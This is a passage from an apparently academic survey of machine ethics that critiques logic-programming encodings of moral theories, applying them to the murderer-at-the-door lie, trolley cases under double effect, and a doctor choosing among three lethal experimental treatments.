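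| Theory | Madrid, 2025 | Madrid, 2026 | Cemetery, 2025 | Cemetery, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontologism | no | no | no | no |
| Local principialism | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Counterfactual principialism | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Expected consequentialism | yes | yes, with escape | no | no |
| Actual consequentialism | no | yes | no | no |

Two verdicts changed. Counterfactual principialism used to forbid the cemetery lie because it led to a worse outcome than honesty. Pablo expects the lie to turn out better, since he thinks honesty would get Ramon killed, so the earlier comparison almost certainly counted Ramon's actual death. With the 2026 scores, the actual totals are −4 for the cemetery lie and −3 for the honest answer, which gives the 2025 verdict. Calculating both totals from Pablo's beliefs reverses the order and makes the lie permissible.

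The other change is in how actual consequentialism judges the Madrid lie. In 2025 Icard and colleagues added up the consequences of both lies and gave the pair a single verdict, so the death caused by the cemetery lie also counted against the Madrid lie. With the later scores, the pair would total −7, from one harm after the Madrid lie and one killing after the cemetery lie. The 2026 program evaluates each reply separately, so the Madrid lie has an actual total of −3, and no other reply in the original story scores higher.

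Expected consequentialism rules out the cemetery lie in both the 2025 talk and the 2026 program, but for different reasons. In the talk, the reason was Ramon's death, although Pablo did not expect him to die. In the program, the reason is that Pablo expects the Falangists to harm him, whereas he could name Madrid and expect to escape. Under deontologism, the lie violated the maxims against both dishonesty and murder in 2025, but in the 2026 program, which uses Pablo's beliefs, it violates only the one against dishonesty.

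These revisions make the program more faithful to the theories. A theory that judges people by what they expect should not condemn Pablo for a death he could not foresee. The revisions also undermine the talk's conclusion that most theories reject the cemetery lie. Four of the five theories rejected it in 2025, three reject it in the 2026 program, and only two reject it in the table that leaves out silence and escape. The count depends on how the theories are encoded and which alternatives Pablo is given.

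In 2025, counterfactual principialism excused a lie only if the other person did not deserve the truth and the lie had better consequences than honesty. Another revision in the 2026 version drops the first condition, which affects the story about the friend. If the 2026 version had kept that condition and counted only murderers as undeserving, both forms of principialism would forbid lying to the friend, and the story would not distinguish between them.

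### Guessing, joking and misleading with the truth

Icard and colleagues acknowledge that their program cannot represent an undecided speaker, because anything missing from Pablo's beliefs counts as something he thinks false. Suppose he has no idea where Ramon is, so the programmer deletes the family's house from his beliefs without replacing it. Naming any place would then count as dishonest, and Pablo would not expect any of these answers to lead to Ramon's death. The program therefore cannot express bullshit, which Icard and colleagues define, following Sakama and colleagues, as asserting something while believing neither it nor its negation.

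Counterfactual principialism also gives an odd verdict when Pablo is undecided about where Ramon is. Its exception compares a lie with naming the place where Pablo believes Ramon to be, and an undecided Pablo has no such belief. The exception therefore never applies, and the rule forbids him to name any place, even to murderers. Local principialism would still let him name any of the three.

The program does not represent an intention to deceive either. It treats a mismatch between what Pablo says and what he believes as a substitute for one. Sakama and colleagues use a logic with separate symbols for communication, belief and intention. Their conditions for the most common definition of lying amount to

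C<sub>ab</sub>σ ∧ B<sub>a</sub>¬σ ∧ I<sub>a</sub>B<sub>b</sub>σ.

Under the formula, speaker *a* lies to hearer *b* when *a* tells *b* that σ is true, believes that σ is false, and intends *b* to believe σ. σ does not have to be false, so the cemetery answer can still be a lie.

The last condition matters if Pablo names Madrid sarcastically and does not want anyone to believe him. He is not lying by this definition, but the 2026 program classifies his answer as dishonest and deontologism forbids it.

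The opposite problem arises if Pablo tries to mislead the Falangists with the truth. Suppose he names the family's house to keep them away, because he thinks they will not believe him. The programmer can represent this by deleting the house from the places that Pablo believes they would find credible. His answer is still honest, and he no longer expects a search or a killing, so deontologism permits it even though he hopes to deceive them. Icard and colleagues do not model deception as an intended change in someone's beliefs. They leave that to future work, which they expect to require a modal logic that can represent beliefs about other people's beliefs.

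## The trolley problem encoded in the event calculus

Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967. Programs that encode it need a proxy for an intention to kill, much as the program about Pablo needed one for an intention to deceive. In the switch case, a runaway train will kill five workers unless an agent diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the push case, the agent can save the five only by pushing an onlooker off a bridge into the train's path. Respondents tend to accept the switch and reject the push, although each kills one person and saves five.

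The doctrine of double effect offers an explanation. It permits an act with a good and a bad effect on four conditions:

1. The act itself is good or neutral.
2. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
3. The agent intends only the good effect.
4. The good effect is at least as great as the bad one.

Throwing the switch saves the five whether or not anyone is on the side track, but the push saves them only because the train hits the onlooker. A program that applies the doctrine has to represent this difference.

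### Killings that the programmer labels

Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic* (2007), put the difference into the names of the outcomes. With some names shortened and some conditions reordered, their rules for the two cases are:

```
diverted ← throw_switch.
kill(1) ← diverted, on_side(P), human(P).
end(saved, ni_kill(N)) ← kill(N), diverted.

on_track(P) ← shove(P).
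stopped_by(P) ← heavy(P), on_track(P).
kill(1) ← on_track(P), human(P).
end(saved, i_kill(N)) ← stopped_by(P), human(P), kill(N).
```

The label `i_kill` marks an intentional killing and `ni_kill` an unintentional one. Decisions such as `throw_switch` are abducibles, statements that the solver may assume to derive their consequences. The agent can always watch and let the five die instead. A constraint removes every answer set with an intentional killing, and a preference rule then keeps the decision that leads to fewer deaths.

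Pereira and Saptawijaya ran six cases and compared the results with judgments that John Mikhail had reported from experiments.

| Case | What would save the five | People's judgment | Program's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | a switch to a parallel track, where a man dies | permissible | throw the switch |
| Footbridge | shoving a heavy man onto the track | impermissible | watch |
| Loop track | a switch to a loop, where a heavy man slows the trolley | impermissible | watch |
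| Man-in-front | a switch to a track where a rock slows the trolley, with a man in front of the rock | permissible | throw the switch |
| Drop man | a switch that drops a heavy man onto the track | impermissible | watch |
| Collapse bridge | a switch that drops a bridge onto the track, with a man on it | permissible | throw the switch |

If a heavy rock is available on the footbridge or the loop, the program uses the rock. In the three permissible cases, the preference rule leaves saving the five as the program's only option, whereas the people in the experiments judged it merely permissible.

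Berreby and colleagues object that the programmer has written the moral answer into the program. Nothing in `stopped_by(P), human(P), kill(N)` shows that a killing is intentional, so that judgment comes entirely from the label. They add that the program hard-codes the link between an action and its outcome instead of inferring it, and that each new case needs a new program.

This is right about the bystander case, where the rule attaches `ni_kill` to turning the trolley, but less fair to the other cases. The longer version of *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic* (2009) prints the code for all six cases, and five of them use essentially the same two rules. A killing is intentional if a human being stops or slows the trolley, and unintentional if an object does. The solver derives the label from the physical facts that the programmer supplies for each case.

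Still, this is a crude account of using someone as a means, because `kill(N)` does not record who died. Suppose a man in a protective suit stops the trolley and survives, while debris kills somebody else. Given `kill(1)`, the rule would label that death intentional.

In *Logic Programming for Modeling Morality*, Saptawijaya and Pereira accept that they modelled each case individually. They say they want to show that logic programming has features suited to different parts of moral thinking, not to defend the doctrine or resolve the dilemmas. They compare the constraint to a quick, intuitive refusal to use harm as a means, and the preference rule to slower reasoning about outcomes. Psychologists draw a similar distinction in the dual-process model of moral judgment.

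Their later work also replaces the labels. In *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality*, Pereira and Saptawijaya test whether a bad effect is a means by asking whether the agent would have achieved the goal without it. One of their examples compares two bombings, each of which ends a war and kills civilians. With some steps merged, the rules are:

```
% terror bombing
end_war ← fear.     fear ← deaths.     deaths ← bomb_city.

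% tactical bombing
end_war ← base_destroyed.     base_destroyed ← bomb_base.
deaths ← bomb_base.
```

The solver uses abduction to find the decision that explains both the deaths and the end of the war. It then makes `deaths` false, leaves everything else in place, and checks whether `end_war` still follows. In the terror bombing case, `end_war` no longer follows, so the deaths were a means and the doctrine forbids the act. In the tactical bombing case, `end_war` still follows, so the deaths were a side effect. The programmer supplies only causal rules, which answers the objection about labels.

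### Actions, automatic events and priority

Berreby and colleagues also wanted the solver to work out what is a means, but they traced chains of events instead of testing counterfactuals. Their program keeps a description of the world, with no moral terms, separate from the ethical rules. In shortened notation, with G for a person or group and B for a section of track, the description includes:

```
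precondition(on(train, B), run(B)).
effect(run(main(N)), on(train, main(N+1))).
effect(run(side(N)), on(train, side(N+1))).

precondition(on(train, B), crash(G, B)).
precondition(on(G, B), crash(G, B)).
effect(crash(G, B), neg(alive(G))).
effect(crash(G, B), neg(on(train, B))).

precondition(on(train, main(0)), switch).
effect(switch, neg(on(train, main(0)))).
effect(switch, on(train, side(0))).

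precondition(on(G, bridge), push(G, B)).
effect(push(G, B), on(G, B)).
```

An effect with `neg` ends a fluent. The agent chooses between the actions `switch` and `push` at time 0. `run` and `crash` are automatic events, and neither occurs if another possible event has priority over it:

```
overtaken(E1, T) ← possible(E1, T), possible(E2, T),
                   priority(E2, E1), E1 ≠ E2.
occurs(E, T) ← automatic(E), possible(E, T), not overtaken(E, T).
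```

A crash has priority over running, so a train that hits someone stops. The train's position is also an exception to the law of inertia and holds for only one moment, because otherwise the train would remain on every section it had passed.

### Consequence and prevention

The solver builds causal chains from events and fluents that actually occur or hold:

```
consequence(E, F) ← occurs(E, T), holds(F, T+1), effect(E, F).
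consequence(F, E) ← holds(F, T), occurs(E, T), precondition(F, E).
consequence(X, Z) ← consequence(X, Y), consequence(Y, Z).
```

Everything that occurs or holds is also a consequence of itself. The second rule counts every precondition as a cause, but later work distinguishes causing an event from enabling it.

Berreby and colleagues prefer actual causal chains to counterfactuals because of cases with a backup cause. Suzy breaks a bottle with a rock, but if she had not thrown it, Billy would have broken the bottle with his. The rules still count Suzy's throw as the cause, because only her throw is part of the chain that occurred.

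Saving the five is a matter of prevention, which involves something that did not occur. In the program, an event E1 prevents an event E2 if:

- E1 ends a fluent from which a chain of possible effects and preconditions leads to E2.
- All other preconditions of E2 hold.
- E2 never occurs.

The second condition does not guarantee that E2 would have occurred without E1, although the authors say it does. The solver checks only the preconditions of E2 itself, not anything that might have broken the chain earlier.

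Suppose an emergency brake would stop the train on section 3 of the main track, just before the five. If the agent throws the switch, the program counts this as saving the five, although it only kills the person on the side track. The counterfactual test has the opposite weakness. If the agent pushes the onlooker, the five would have survived even without the collision, so the test classes his death as a side effect and permits the push. The event calculus program forbids the push because the collision did stop the train.

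Pereira and Saptawijaya face a related problem in a case where two allied countries both bomb civilians. Either country's killings would be enough to frighten the enemy, so the war would still end if only one country's killings were removed. Pereira and Saptawijaya therefore treat the bombing as a joint action and remove both countries' killings at once. This works for causes that operate together, but not for a brake that would have operated only if the push had not happened.

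### Switch and push, moment by moment

At time 0 the train is on section 0 of the main track, the five are on section 4, and one person, here called the walker, is on section 3 of the side track. The onlooker is on the bridge. The answer sets that Berreby and colleagues published give the following sequences.

| Time | Switch | Push |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the agent throws the switch; the train also runs on from `main(0)` | the agent pushes the onlooker onto `main(2)`; the train runs on from `main(0)` |
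| 1 | the train is on both `side(0)` and `main(1)`, but runs on only from `side(0)` | the train runs on from `main(1)` |
| 2 | it runs on from `side(1)` | it hits and kills the onlooker on `main(2)` and stops |
| 3 | it runs on from `side(2)` | |
| 4 | it hits and kills the walker on `side(3)` and stops | |
| What prevents the crash with the five | the switch | the crash with the onlooker |

The last row contains the difference that the doctrine needs, and no programmer has labelled either death.

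At time 1 of the switch case, however, the train is in two places. The switch puts it on the side track, but the train also starts running along the main track at time 0. The published answer set says that another event overtakes `run(main(1))`, which requires a priority for running on the side track:

```
priority(run(side(M)), run(main(N))).
```

The paper does not print this fact. Without it, the train would continue along both tracks and kill all six people at time 4. The printed facts about the train's position and the priority of crashes also use names that match nothing else in the code, so the program that produced the answer sets must have differed from the printed one. The *Software* page of EthicAA, a research project on ethics and autonomous agents, lists an implementation for the solver Clingo.

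### The rule that forbids the push

The ethical rules begin by defining an undesirable event as one that ends a right, which the program treats as a special kind of fluent. Being alive is the right that matters here, so every fatal crash is undesirable. This rule then forbids the push:

```
impermissible(A, T) ← undesirable(E1), undesirable(E2),
                      prevents(E1, E2),
                      consequence(A, E1), occurs(A, T).
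```

A is the push, E1 the crash with the onlooker, and E2 the crash with the five. The push puts the onlooker on the track, which is a precondition of E1, and E1 prevents E2. The rule does not apply to the switch, because the crash with the walker prevents no other death. Three similar rules cover the other ways a bad effect can lead to a good one, such as a bad event causing a desirable one.

The doctrine's last condition compares the good and bad effects. Berreby and colleagues print the rule for a good event that the agent causes and say that three more rules cover the cases involving prevention. The trolley problem needs this one:

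```
impermissible(A, T) ← occurs(A, T), consequence(A, E1),
                      prevents(A, E2),
                      undesirable(E1), undesirable(E2),
                      weight(E1, N1), weight(E2, N2), N1 > N2.
```

The weight of a crash is the number of people it hits. Throwing the switch leads to a crash of weight 1 and prevents one of weight 5, so the rule does not apply. The authors report that with five people on the side track and one on the main track, throwing the switch becomes impermissible because 5 is greater than 1.

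They do not say what the agent should do instead. The program offers only two actions:

```
1 {occurs(push(onlooker, main(2)), 0), occurs(switch, 0)} 1.
← occurs(A, T), impermissible(A, T).
```

Reversing the numbers does not make the push permissible, because the push still uses the onlooker's death as a means. The constraint therefore removes both actions, so the program has no answer set. The agent cannot choose to do nothing, which would kill one person but violate no rule. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) treats the deaths that follow from inaction as a necessary part of an encoding of the trolley problem.

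Replacing the first 1 with 0 lets the agent do nothing. With the numbers reversed, the agent does nothing in the only answer set. With the original numbers, there are two answer sets, because the agent may throw the switch or let the five die. This fits the doctrine, which sets conditions for permissible acts but does not require a rescue. The paper's single answer set, in which the agent throws the switch, depends on excluding inaction.

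### A death that saves nobody

If nobody is on the main track, pushing the onlooker in front of the train kills him for no reason, yet none of the rules forbids it. His death is not a means to anything good, and the rules for comparing effects do not apply because each requires both a bad effect and a good one. The program therefore permits the push when it would save nobody, although it forbids it when it would save five people. It also permits the agent to divert the train from an empty track into the walker.

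Berreby and colleagues describe the doctrine the other way round: acts with bad consequences are wrong unless the conditions for an exception hold. Their program uses weak permission, meaning that it counts an act as permissible whenever it cannot derive a prohibition. Two more rules restore the doctrine's starting point:

```
excused(A, E1) ← consequence(A, X), prevents(X, E2),
                 undesirable(E2),
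                 weight(E1, N1), weight(E2, N2), N2 ≥ N1.
impermissible(A, T) ← occurs(A, T), consequence(A, E1),
                      undesirable(E1), not excused(A, E1).
```

A bad effect now makes an act impermissible unless the act, or something it causes, prevents a harm at least as great. In the original case, the switch has this excuse. The push has it too, but the rule about means still forbids it. Without the five, neither act has an excuse. (A full version would also excuse acts that cause a sufficiently good event.)

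### Neutral acts, intended means and headcounts

The program treats pushing someone as neutral because the push directly changes only that person's location. Berreby and colleagues argue that pushing a person off a bridge is wrong, but that pushing is not wrong in itself, as stealing and lying are. A programmer could instead add a right not to be pushed. The push would then be undesirable in itself, and the doctrine's first condition would forbid it even if nobody died, but that condition would also forbid pushing a child out of the train's path.

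As printed, the first condition cannot forbid anything, because it derives `impermissible(A)`, without a time, while the constraint removes only acts for which the program derives `impermissible(A, T)`. If a programmer added a lie and marked it as undesirable in itself, as the authors would, the program would still permit it. Adding the time to the rule corrects this.

The encoding also merges the conditions about means and intention. The paper argues that using an event as a means amounts to intending it, so one rule can cover both unless a program represents intentions explicitly. But an agent can intend a death that is not a means to saving anyone. Suppose the agent hates the walker and throws the switch to kill him. The five survive whether or not he dies, so the program permits the act, although it violates the condition that the agent intend only the good effect.

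Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, therefore keep the two conditions apart. They write I(*a*, *t*, φ) to mean that agent *a* intends φ at time *t*. An act passes only if the agent intends at least one good effect and no intention to bring about a bad one can be derived. If the agent's hatred and its aim were stated, this version would forbid throwing the switch. They argue that ordinary logic programs handle intentions and beliefs badly and can easily become inconsistent when used to represent them. Their method still needs information about what the agent intends, which cannot be derived from the positions of trains and people.

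Some philosophers would not want intention to affect the verdict. In *The Potential of Logic Programming as a Computational Tool to Model Morality*, Saptawijaya and Pereira discuss T. M. Scanlon's argument that the doctrine of double effect confuses whether an act is permissible with whether the agent decided on it in the right way. On this view, the agent who hates the walker does something permissible for a terrible reason, so the program's verdict is correct. Scanlon allows exceptions, such as threats, discrimination and failed attempts to do harm. His argument supports leaving the hatred out, but it also removes much of the reason for encoding the doctrine.

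When harm is weighed by headcount, the result depends on how the programmer groups people, because the rule compares individual crashes instead of adding them up. Suppose the programmer lists two people on the side track as one group and the five workers as five groups of one. Throwing the switch then causes one crash of weight 2 and prevents five crashes of weight 1. Since 2 is greater than 1, the program forbids throwing the switch, although doing so would kill two people and save five. Listing the workers as one group makes it permissible. Adding up the deaths on each side would remove this dependence.

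### The loop case

Berreby and colleagues leave for later work the doctrine of triple effect, which Frances Kamm proposed for cases that double effect seems to handle badly. The best known is the loop, where the side track leads back to the five and only the walker's body stops the train from reaching them. Their rules can already represent it. The programmer replaces the effect of running on from `side(3)`:

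```
effect(run(side(3)), on(train, main(3))).
```

The events are the same as in the switch case up to time 4, when the train hits the walker and stops. But a chain of possible events now leads from `side(3)` through `main(3)` to the five. The crash with the walker breaks that chain, so the solver derives that this crash prevents the one with the five. The rule that forbade the push now forbids the switch. If the loop is empty, the train reaches the five at time 6, and the solver correctly derives that the switch has not prevented their deaths.

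The man-in-front case needs another change. In this case, a rock stops the train, and the man in front of the rock dies without helping to save anyone. But in the 2015 program, every crash stops the train, including a crash into a person. The solver would therefore treat the man's death as the means and forbid the switch, contrary to the judgment in Mikhail's experiments. To get the reported judgment, the programmer has to specify that only heavy objects stop the train, as Pereira and Saptawijaya did.

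It is less clear whether the program should forbid diverting the trolley in the loop case. Pereira and Saptawijaya first reported that people judged this impermissible. In a later paper on counterfactuals, they cited another experiment in which 56% judged it permissible, and said that most moral philosophers agree. Agreement with the majority is therefore weak evidence for either verdict on the loop case.

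Kamm distinguishes acting in order to bring about a harm from acting because the harm will occur. In the loop case, she argues, the agent diverts the train because it will hit the man, not in order to hit him. Pereira and Saptawijaya represent this by asking whether someone deliberately put the man on the track. He is already on the loop, so they permit the diversion. If the agent also has to push him onto an empty loop, they forbid it.

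The event calculus can make the same distinction if this rule replaces the one about means, with G restricted to people:

```
impermissible(A, T) ← occurs(A, T), consequence(A, on(G, B)),
                      consequence(on(G, B), crash(G, B)),
                      prevents(crash(G, B), E2), undesirable(E2).
```

The rule permits the diversion because the walker's position on the loop is not a consequence of the switch, but it still forbids the push because the onlooker's position on the track is a consequence of the push. Kamm's distinction, however, concerns the agent's reasons, not who moved the victim. The rule would also permit an agent to divert the train in order to hit the walker, which her doctrine forbids.

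The agent's knowledge can also change the verdict. Saptawijaya and Pereira describe a foggy day on which the agent cannot see that the side track loops back. As far as the agent knows, the five will be safe once the train leaves the main track, so the counterfactual test classes the man's death as a side effect and permits the diversion. When the fog lifts, the same test forbids it. The 2015 program contains only the actual layout of the tracks, so it would forbid the diversion in both situations. Judging the agent by what was visible at the time would require a second list for the agent's beliefs, like the one Icard and colleagues wrote for Pablo.

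## A doctor's three treatments judged by eight moral theories

*A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2017) extends the 2015 trolley program, which applies a single doctrine, into a framework that can be used to judge the same acts by many moral theories. Its test case is a doctor who must choose between three experimental treatments, each of which kills some of the patients.

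### Four models in one program

The framework has four models. The action model derives what happens after each act, and the causal model traces the act's consequences. Together, these two correspond to the morally neutral part of the 2015 program. A model of the good then classifies events as good or bad and weights them, and a model of the right determines which acts are permissible. A consequentialist theory of the right needs a theory of the good, but a simple ban on killing needs only the causal model.

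Some theories also have to compare acts, and a rule can compare treatments only if they are in the same answer set. Berreby and colleagues therefore label every event with the simulation it occurs in. The doctor gives Alpha in one simulation, Beta in another and Gamma in a third. A single answer set contains all three simulations and every theory's verdict on every treatment.

Because the models are separate, a programmer can replace one and keep the others. *Cadre déclaratif modulaire d'évaluation d'actions selon différents principes éthiques* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2018) revised the framework and applied it to the trolley problem as well, this time with two people on the side track. Act utilitarianism, which requires the best total outcome, permits only the push, because pushing kills one person instead of two. The doctrine of double effect permits only the switch.

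### The treatments and the verdicts

The disease is harrowing but not fatal. If the doctor treats 100 patients, the results are:

| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 |

Thirty of the patients whom Gamma cures recover only because they receive organs from the 30 whom it kills.

Berreby and colleagues try two theories of the good, one based on the value of helpfulness and the other on the right to life. In the first, curing a patient displays helpfulness, killing a patient displays its opposite, and leaving a patient unchanged displays neither. The table shows which treatments each theory of the right permits in the two cases.

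| Theory of the right | Forbids an act if | Permits, counting helpfulness | Permits, counting the right to life |
|---|---|---|---|
| No purely harmful acts | it has bad consequences and no good ones | all three | all three |
| Least bad consequence | its worst consequence is worse than another act's | Alpha | Alpha |
| Benefits versus costs | its total is negative | Beta, Gamma | all three |
| Act utilitarianism | another act has a higher total | Gamma | Alpha |
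| Rule utilitarianism | all the acts under the same rule have a negative combined total | all three | all three |
| Code of conduct | it causes a killing | none | none |
| Kant's formula of humanity | it affects people in a way that is not an aim | none | none |
| Double effect | it uses a bad effect as a means, or its total is negative | Beta | Alpha, Beta |

### Why act utilitarianism changes its choice

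With helpfulness as the value, each cure counts as 1 and each death as −1. The totals are 15 − 20 = −5 for Alpha, 30 − 25 = 5 for Beta and 50 − 30 = 20 for Gamma, so under act utilitarianism the doctor should choose Gamma.

The rules for rights work differently. In shortened notation, with `involves(E, X)` meaning that event E involves X patients, they are:

```
bad(E, X, M)  ← involves(E, X), ends(E, M), right(M).
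good(E, X, M) ← involves(E, X), not ends(E, M), right(M).
```

Under the second rule, any event that involves people and does not violate a right is good. Leaving a patient ill therefore counts as much as a cure. Alpha's total becomes 15 + 65 − 20 = 60, Beta's 30 + 45 − 25 = 50, and Gamma's 50 + 20 − 30 = 40. The order reverses, and act utilitarianism chooses Alpha.

Since every patient who survives counts as 1, a treatment that kills D of the 100 patients always has a total of

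(100 − D) − D = 100 − 2D.

Because cures make no difference, a drug that kills 40 patients and leaves the other 60 ill would have a total of 20. The rules against purely harmful acts and against negative totals would permit it, as would double effect.

In 2018 Berreby and colleagues dropped the second rule because they no longer thought respecting a right was enough to make an event good. An event is now good if it restores a state that a right protects, as a cure restores health. They also gave good and bad effects separate weights, because many people think doing harm is worse than failing to do good. Finally, they tried adding respect for the dead as a value, which each transplant violates. Under these options, the three treatments have the following totals.

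| What counts | Alpha | Beta | Gamma | Act utilitarian choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| helpfulness | −5 | 5 | 20 | Gamma |
| helpfulness, each death counting double | −25 | −20 | −10 | Gamma |
| helpfulness, each death counting four times | −65 | −70 | −70 | Alpha |
| helpfulness and respect for the dead | −5 | 5 | −10 | Beta |
| right to life, 2017 rules | 60 | 50 | 40 | Alpha |
| right to life, 2018 rules | −20 | −25 | −30 | Alpha |
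| rights to life and health, 2018 rules | −5 | 5 | 20 | Gamma |

To restore the original choice, the programmer has to add a right to health as well as the new definition of a good event. If life is the only right, the program still ignores cures and act utilitarianism still chooses Alpha.

Act utilitarianism chooses each of the three treatments in at least one row, although its rule never changes. Counting deaths double is a defensible choice when the disease does not kill, but it makes every total negative, so the rule about benefits and costs would forbid all three treatments. Berreby and colleagues say they aim to move the burden of moral reasoning from the programmer to the program, but here the programmer's weights largely determine which treatments are chosen or forbidden.

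### Grouping patients and treatments

Rule utilitarianism permits Alpha in 2017 although Alpha kills more patients than it cures. The programmer lists all three treatments as instances of one rule about giving uncertain cures, and their total is −5 + 5 + 20 = 20. The verdict on Alpha therefore depends on which other drugs the doctor has. If Alpha were the only treatment listed, the total would be −5 and the program would forbid it.

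The 2018 version groups the treatments by whether their drugs have been tested on animals, so Alpha falls under one rule and Beta and Gamma under another. Alpha is impermissible, while Beta and Gamma are permissible with a combined total of 25. When respect for the dead is included, their total falls to 5 − 10 = −5 and both become impermissible. Beta fails even though it involves no transplants, because it shares a rule with Gamma.

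The principle of the least bad consequence depends on how the programmer groups patients. In the 2017 paper, all the deaths from a treatment form one event, so Alpha's 20 deaths are less bad than Beta's 25. In the 2018 paper, Berreby and colleagues divide the patients into 20 groups of five. The worst event under any treatment is then the death of five people, so the principle permits all three treatments. A second version of the principle, which adds up the deaths, again permits only Alpha.

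They also say that if the doctor had a further treatment that cured some patients and killed nobody, the version based on single events would permit only that treatment. The printed rules do not give this result, because they compare two events only if both are bad. The harmless treatment causes no bad event, so the rules cannot show that the others are worse. The 2017 rules avoid this fault by giving every event a weight, including good ones.

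### A rule with the wrong name

The program's rule for the last condition of double effect refers to the rule about benefits and costs:

```
impermissible(benCosts, A) ← total(A, N), N < 0.
impermissible(dde3, A) ← impermissible(benefitsCosts, A).
```

No rule in the paper defines `benefitsCosts`, so the second line never applies. Alpha's deaths are not a means to its cures, and giving a drug is not bad in itself. Alpha is therefore permissible under double effect in the printed program, but impermissible in the published results, which take helpfulness into account. Writing `benCosts` in both lines gives the published verdict. Berreby and colleagues link to a repository with the complete source code, and the program that produced their results presumably used matching names.

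The 2018 paper shortens the name of the first rule to `benC`, but the rule for double effect still refers to `benefitsCosts`. The mismatch matters more there because Berreby and colleagues also state that double effect never permits an act that fails the test of benefits and costs. In the program as printed, double effect permits Alpha even though Alpha fails that test.

### Kant's formula of humanity in one line

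Earlier programs for Kant used his universalization test or a fixed ban on lying. This framework instead encodes his formula of humanity. Kant, in *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, states it as a command to treat humanity "in every case as an end withal, never as means only". The 2017 program has one rule for it:

```
impermissible(kant, A) ← consequence(A, E), involves(E, X),
                         not aim(A, E).
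```

The rule forbids an act if it leads to an event that involves people and is not one of the act's aims. The programmer states that the doctor's aim is to cure. Each treatment also kills some patients, so the rule forbids all three.

The rule would forbid them even if nobody died, because leaving a patient unchanged is also an event that involves people. A drug that cured 99 patients and did nothing for the hundredth would be impermissible.

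The rule permits a doctor to poison all 100 patients if the programmer lists their deaths as his aim, because the only event that involves people is then an aim. It would forbid the poisoning if the same deaths were an unwanted side effect.

The program encodes the wrong thing as an end. For Kant, the end is the person, but in the program it is an event that the agent wants to bring about, so killing someone on purpose satisfies the condition just as curing them does.

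In 2018 Berreby and colleagues limited `involves` to events that are bad for someone, and described this as a first approximation. The rule no longer forbids leaving patients unchanged, but it now forbids causing harm unless the harm is the aim, which is close to the opposite of what Kant meant. It also allows the transplants, even when they violate respect for the dead, because a transplant cures its recipient and so counts as an aim. Gamma fails only because of the killings.

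### Who counts as a means

Kant allows us to use other people as means only if we also treat them as ends, so an encoding has to identify both who is a means and who is an end. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen, 2018) defines both. It uses causal models instead of ASP, and the programmer lists each act's goals and whom each act or consequence affects, positively or negatively.

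Write g ▷₊ p if goal g affects person p positively and g ▷₋ p if it affects p negatively. An act treats p as an end if at least one goal benefits p and none harms p:

End(p) = ∃g (Goal(g) ∧ g ▷₊ p) ∧ ∀g (Goal(g) → ¬(g ▷₋ p)).

An act is permissible if everyone it treats as a means is also an end:

∀p (Means(p) → End(p)).

"Means" has two readings. On the first, p is a means if the agent would not have achieved a goal without something that affects p. On the second, p is a means if the act or any of its direct consequences affects p. Only the first reading allows harmful side effects.

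Lindner and Bentzen do not discuss the three treatments, but their definitions apply easily to them. Suppose the doctor's goals are the cures, and the programmer records each death as harming the patient who dies. The table adds a placebo that leaves everyone unchanged and a poison given to kill.

| Rule | Alpha | Beta | Gamma | Placebo | Poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berreby and colleagues, 2017 | no | no | no | no | yes |
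| Berreby and colleagues, 2018 | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Lindner and Bentzen, first reading | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Lindner and Bentzen, second reading | no | no | no | yes | no |

Both readings forbid the poison, because the doctor's goal harms the patients. The first reading also distinguishes Gamma from the other treatments. The patients who die under Gamma are means to curing others, because there would be no organs without their deaths, and none of the doctor's goals benefits them.

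The first reading's verdict depends on how the programmer records the harm, though. Lindner and Bentzen attach the harm in their trolley example to the death, not to pulling the lever, but in their false promise example they attach it to the act of borrowing as well. If the programmer records that giving Alpha itself harms the patients who die, those patients count as means, because giving Alpha also causes the cures. The first reading then forbids Alpha and Beta too.

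Their example of suicide raises a similar problem. Bob wants to kill himself to escape pain. In the model, his death is the goal and does not benefit him, so he is a means but not an end, and suicide is impermissible. If the programmer listed relief from pain as the goal and recorded it as a benefit to Bob, the same definitions would permit suicide. They permit the amputation of his leg because the goal, his survival, benefits him. (Lindner and Bentzen say that Kant allows such amputations, but Kant sets the question aside in the *Groundwork*.) Olson objects that their moral evaluation rests on an informal and subjective notion of what affects people, and the example of suicide supports this objection.

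The definitions are demanding in other cases. If Bob gives Alice flowers only because her delight will please Celia, he acts impermissibly, even though everyone is happier. To act permissibly, he must also want Alice to be happy. Likewise, someone who fights off a murderer must have a goal that benefits the murderer, such as keeping him out of prison.

Yet the definitions permit Bob to let Alice drown, because he does not use her for anything. Lindner and Bentzen therefore add a principle for Kant's wider duties, which requires choosing, from the permissible acts, one whose goals benefit the most people. On the first reading, with the harm attached to the deaths, this principle would select Beta, which cures 30 patients, over Alpha, which cures 15.

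All of these rules omit the test that Kant applies to false promises. He argues that the person deceived "cannot possibly assent to my mode of acting towards him" and so cannot share the end of the action. Applied to the doctor, this makes it important what the patients know. People who understand the risks of an experimental drug may share the aim of finding a cure, even if some of them die. People who believe the drug is safe cannot agree to what the doctor is actually doing. A program could include this condition:

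```
impermissible(kant, A) ← uses(A, P), not can_assent(P, A).
```

The programmer would then have to state who can assent to what, which is the difficult part of Kant's question.

### Ranking principles to reach one verdict

The eight verdicts do not determine which treatment the doctor should give, and Berreby and colleagues leave that decision outside their framework. Taking a vote among the theories would not help, because when helpfulness is the value, four permit Beta and four permit Gamma.

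Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016), in *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, had already proposed a way to choose. Their agents also separate the good from the right, but each ranks its ethical principles. In one of their examples, the murderer's question, the householder may tell the truth, lie or refuse to answer, and the murderer threatens to kill the householder if he does not cooperate.

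| Answer | Do what a moral rule or desire supports | Avoid what a moral rule forbids | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| truth | yes | no | yes |
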